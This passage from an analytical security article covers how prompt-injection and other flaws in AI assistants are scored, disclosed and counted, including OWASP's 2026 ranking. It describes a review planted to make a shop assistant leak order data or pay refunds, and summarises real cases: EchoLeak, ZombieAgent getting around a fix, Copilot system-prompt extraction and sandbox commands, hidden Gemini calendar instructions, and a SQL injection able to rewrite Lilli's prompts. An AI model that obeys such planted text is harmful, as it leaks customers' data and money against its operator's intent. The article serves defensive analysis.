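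A flaw in the retailer's assistant is also hard to record as a CVE entry, because nobody else installs the assistant and its behaviour depends on the developer's model, the retailer's system prompt and whatever is in the document store that day. Microsoft did give EchoLeak a CVE number, even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers, but a flaw in one shop's chatbot will probably never get one.

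The severity depends on what the retailer has connected to the assistant. The table scores the same planted sentence for three versions of the assistant, assuming that anyone can post a review, that the attack works reliably, and that a customer has to ask about the lamp to trigger it.

| What the assistant can reach | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Misleading answers | 4.3 |
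| Customers' orders as well, with outside images loading automatically | Stolen order details, misleading answers | 7.1 |
| A refund tool that pays any card as well | Stolen order details, stolen money | 8.1 |

The retailer could raise the score from 4.3 to 8.1 by adding features, without changing the flaw itself. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) explains a similar idea using a diagram from OWASP's 2026 guide. The diagram's middle ring holds weaknesses that amplify an attack, including excessive agency and improper output handling, and the severity of an injection depends on how many of these weaknesses the application has.

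CVSS has no field for a success rate. It rates an attack's complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, which is a poor description of a review that works in one conversation out of fifty. Rating the complexity as high would lower the score from 7.1 to 5.9, but some customers will still lose their data if enough of them ask about the lamp.

If the retailer deletes the review and blocks its wording, the researcher can reword it. OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT when Radware used ZombieAgent to get around its fix for ShadowLeak. Stopping the chat page from loading outside images is a better repair because it closes that channel whatever the wording. The engineer can also write an ordinary regression test that puts an outside image address in a reply and checks that the browser fetches nothing.

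It helps to treat the finding as two problems. The image loading is a conventional bug that the retailer can fix, but the model's tendency to follow instructions in the review is a separate problem that remains unsolved. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, makes the same distinction in an interview with the security company ReversingLabs, saying that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not.

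Testing the model's side takes many runs. The engineer needs 299 runs without a successful attack to show, with 95% confidence, that the attack now works less than 1% of the time. That result covers only one wording, one model and one set of surrounding text. If the developer updates the model, the flaw may come back, or it may disappear without any change by the retailer. An operator can often stay on a fixed version of a model, but only until the developer withdraws it. Newer versions also aren't always better in every respect, as Anthropic acknowledges of Opus 5.5.

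Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on each run. He would focus on noticing failures quickly and stopping them from recurring, as engineers do to keep large websites running. That seems right for the part of the flaw that remains unfixed, but it would be a poor reason to leave image loading on. The retailer could record "no successes in 299 runs", along with the model, prompt and tools it tested, and repeat the runs whenever one of those changes.

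### Limitation or vulnerability

All this assumes that the company accepts the finding. In December 2025, John Russell, a security engineer, published several findings about Microsoft's Copilot after Microsoft had closed his reports. He had used prompt injection to obtain the system prompt, got forbidden file types past the upload check by encoding them as text, and run commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

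Russell considered these vulnerabilities, arguing that Copilot didn't validate its input properly and that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods. Microsoft told BleepingComputer, a security news site, that the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. It said a report can fall outside them because the finding crosses no security boundary, affects only the requesting user's environment, or reveals only low-privileged information. On its severity scale for AI flaws, Microsoft reserves the top ratings for injections that let an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf.

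The comparison with Claude is good evidence that Microsoft could have made the attacks harder, but it doesn't establish that the attacks harmed anyone. A user who runs commands in their own session's sandbox gains little unless they can escape it or reach someone else's data. Microsoft's decision looks defensible given the findings as Russell described them, and it is consistent with OWASP's view that a leaked system prompt isn't a vulnerability by itself.

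Google had a weaker case in a dispute a few months earlier. The security company FireTail reported in September 2025 that Gemini reads instructions written in characters that people can't see on screen. Such instructions, hidden in a calendar invitation, could make Gemini give false details about a meeting, including its organiser. Google replied that this was social engineering, meaning deception of a person, and not a security bug. But the person deceived is someone other than the attacker, and can't see the hidden text. If Google had applied Microsoft's test of whether anyone else is affected, the report would at least have stayed open for discussion.

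If a vendor classifies a finding as a limitation, it has no reason to request a CVE number, so anyone who later counts CVE entries will miss the finding.

### Default passwords and SQL injection in AI products

In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, where McDonald's job applicants chat with a bot made by Paradox.ai. Their attempts at prompt injection failed. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and guessed "123456" as both the username and the password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant.

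From there they could request an applicant's record by its number. When they lowered the number, they got another applicant's contact details and chat. The numbers went up to about 64 million, though not every record held personal information. This is the same mistake as an order lookup that doesn't check `customer_id`, and a model that followed every instruction would not have prevented it.

Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the report and fixed the record lookup by the end of the next day. It said that nobody except the researchers had used the account, which had been idle since 2019 and should have been shut down. Both repairs were complete, but the company's other passwords could still have been as weak. In July, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that malware had stolen a Paradox.ai employee's passwords, many of them weak and reused.

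CodeWall, a company that tests security with AI agents, reported in March 2026 that its agent had broken into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, through SQL injection. According to CodeWall, Lilli's code used placeholders for values but inserted field names, which the sender of a request could choose, into the query as plain text. The fix is to accept only field names on a fixed list. McKinsey said it fixed the problems within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had obtained client data.

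CodeWall says its agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages. This figure doesn't show how many it copied. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says it could have changed them. An intruder could therefore have rewritten the assistant's instructions for every employee with one database command. No injection filter would have detected this change, because the new text would have arrived as the operator's own instructions.

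Both products had well-understood flaws with known fixes. An operator that spends its whole security budget on prompt injection could easily leave such flaws unfixed.

### How OWASP counted incidents

For its 2026 list, OWASP tried to check practitioners' opinions against actual incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them. About one record in seven lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639.

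The ranking gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data a quarter. Earlier editions used the vote alone. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders defend the split by arguing that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The incident data can still move an entry when it differs greatly from the vote, as happened with misinformation.

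Prompt injection came first in the vote. By incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. OWASP can't simply have averaged the two rankings, because even eleventh place by incidents would give prompt injection

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If sensitive information disclosure came second in the vote, any incident rank better than eighth would have put it ahead of prompt injection on combined rank. Invicti describes it as the one entry where vote and data fully agree, so it should have finished first by that method. Presumably OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection had a large lead in the vote.

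The total of 6,639 also combines records from vulnerability databases, which list known flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, with records from harm databases, which list damage that often involved no attacker. It is therefore not a count of attacks or of victims.

OWASP's separate review of exploits from early 2026 shows how much incident counts depend on what is included. The review covers eight major incidents between 1 January and 11 April, according to Claw Times. One is a serious crime, a breach of Mexican government agencies, but the attackers used Claude to help carry it out rather than attacking an LLM application.

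Comparisons between years also need care because the categories keep changing. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, points out that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 list and now means Unbounded Consumption. If a retailer filed its findings by number alone, its problems would seem to change suddenly in August 2026. Some cases may also move to another list, since OWASP now covers models that act as agents in a separate top ten.

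### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP explains the count by a "defense effect", in which security teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Anthropic's own tests give this some support, because its safeguards for browser agents made successful attacks much rarer, and a failed attack leaves no incident to record.

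But Nasr and colleagues had very little trouble breaking defences, which suggests that strong defences don't explain the low count. Steve Wilson, who co-leads OWASP's project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, the defences holding the count down must lie outside the model, such as narrower tools and tighter permissions. Those would also prevent incidents of excessive agency, yet Invicti reports that the incident data supported moving that category up to third. Both could be true if the teams that limit permissions are different from the ones whose agents cause damage. In that case, OWASP's explanation applies to only some of the field.

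Under-reporting would produce the same low number. A vendor may decide that an injection is a limitation and publish nothing. An operator may never notice one, because a refund triggered by a planted review looks like any other in the accounts. Classification could hide others, since a record of that refund might describe the money and the tool but not the text that caused it. If each record went into a single category, this one would probably count as excessive agency, which would help explain why that category ranked high in the data while injection ranked low.

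The remaining possibility is that practitioners overestimate the risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what people worry about, while the incident data reflects actual harm. Prompt injection is the most famous attack on these systems, but many of the well-known cases, including EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar attack, were researchers' demonstrations with no known victims. Criminals may prefer easier methods, such as guessing weak passwords like "123456". People who work in security also have some interest in the answer, including Wilson, who is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*).

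A low count doesn't settle this either, because risk depends on how severe the harm is as well as how often it happens. A rare attack that empties a finance director's mailbox could reasonably rank above a common one that produces rude text. Still, the low count isn't evidence for first place. Invicti writes that low incident counts mean "the defenses are working", but high counts would have seemed to justify the same ranking just as well.

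Investigators could separate the explanations by sampling operators' logs, looking for planted instructions and checking how often the assistant obeyed them. If defence explains the low count, poorly protected assistants should have far more successful attacks than well-protected ones. Many unreported successes would point to under-reporting. If even poorly protected assistants rarely met a real attack, practitioners have probably been overestimating how common the attacks are. OWASP's incident records can't answer this, because they don't include how many attempts were made or how many assistants are in use. On the evidence so far, under-reporting and classification seem likely to explain a good part of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

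The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will produce some additional reports. Since 11 September 2026, it has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Constantin reports penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and notes that the Act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. The vendor of the shop software would have to report it if criminals exploited the order-tracking page, but the retailer that connected its own assistant to an overly permissive refund tool probably wouldn't have to report an attack on that setup.
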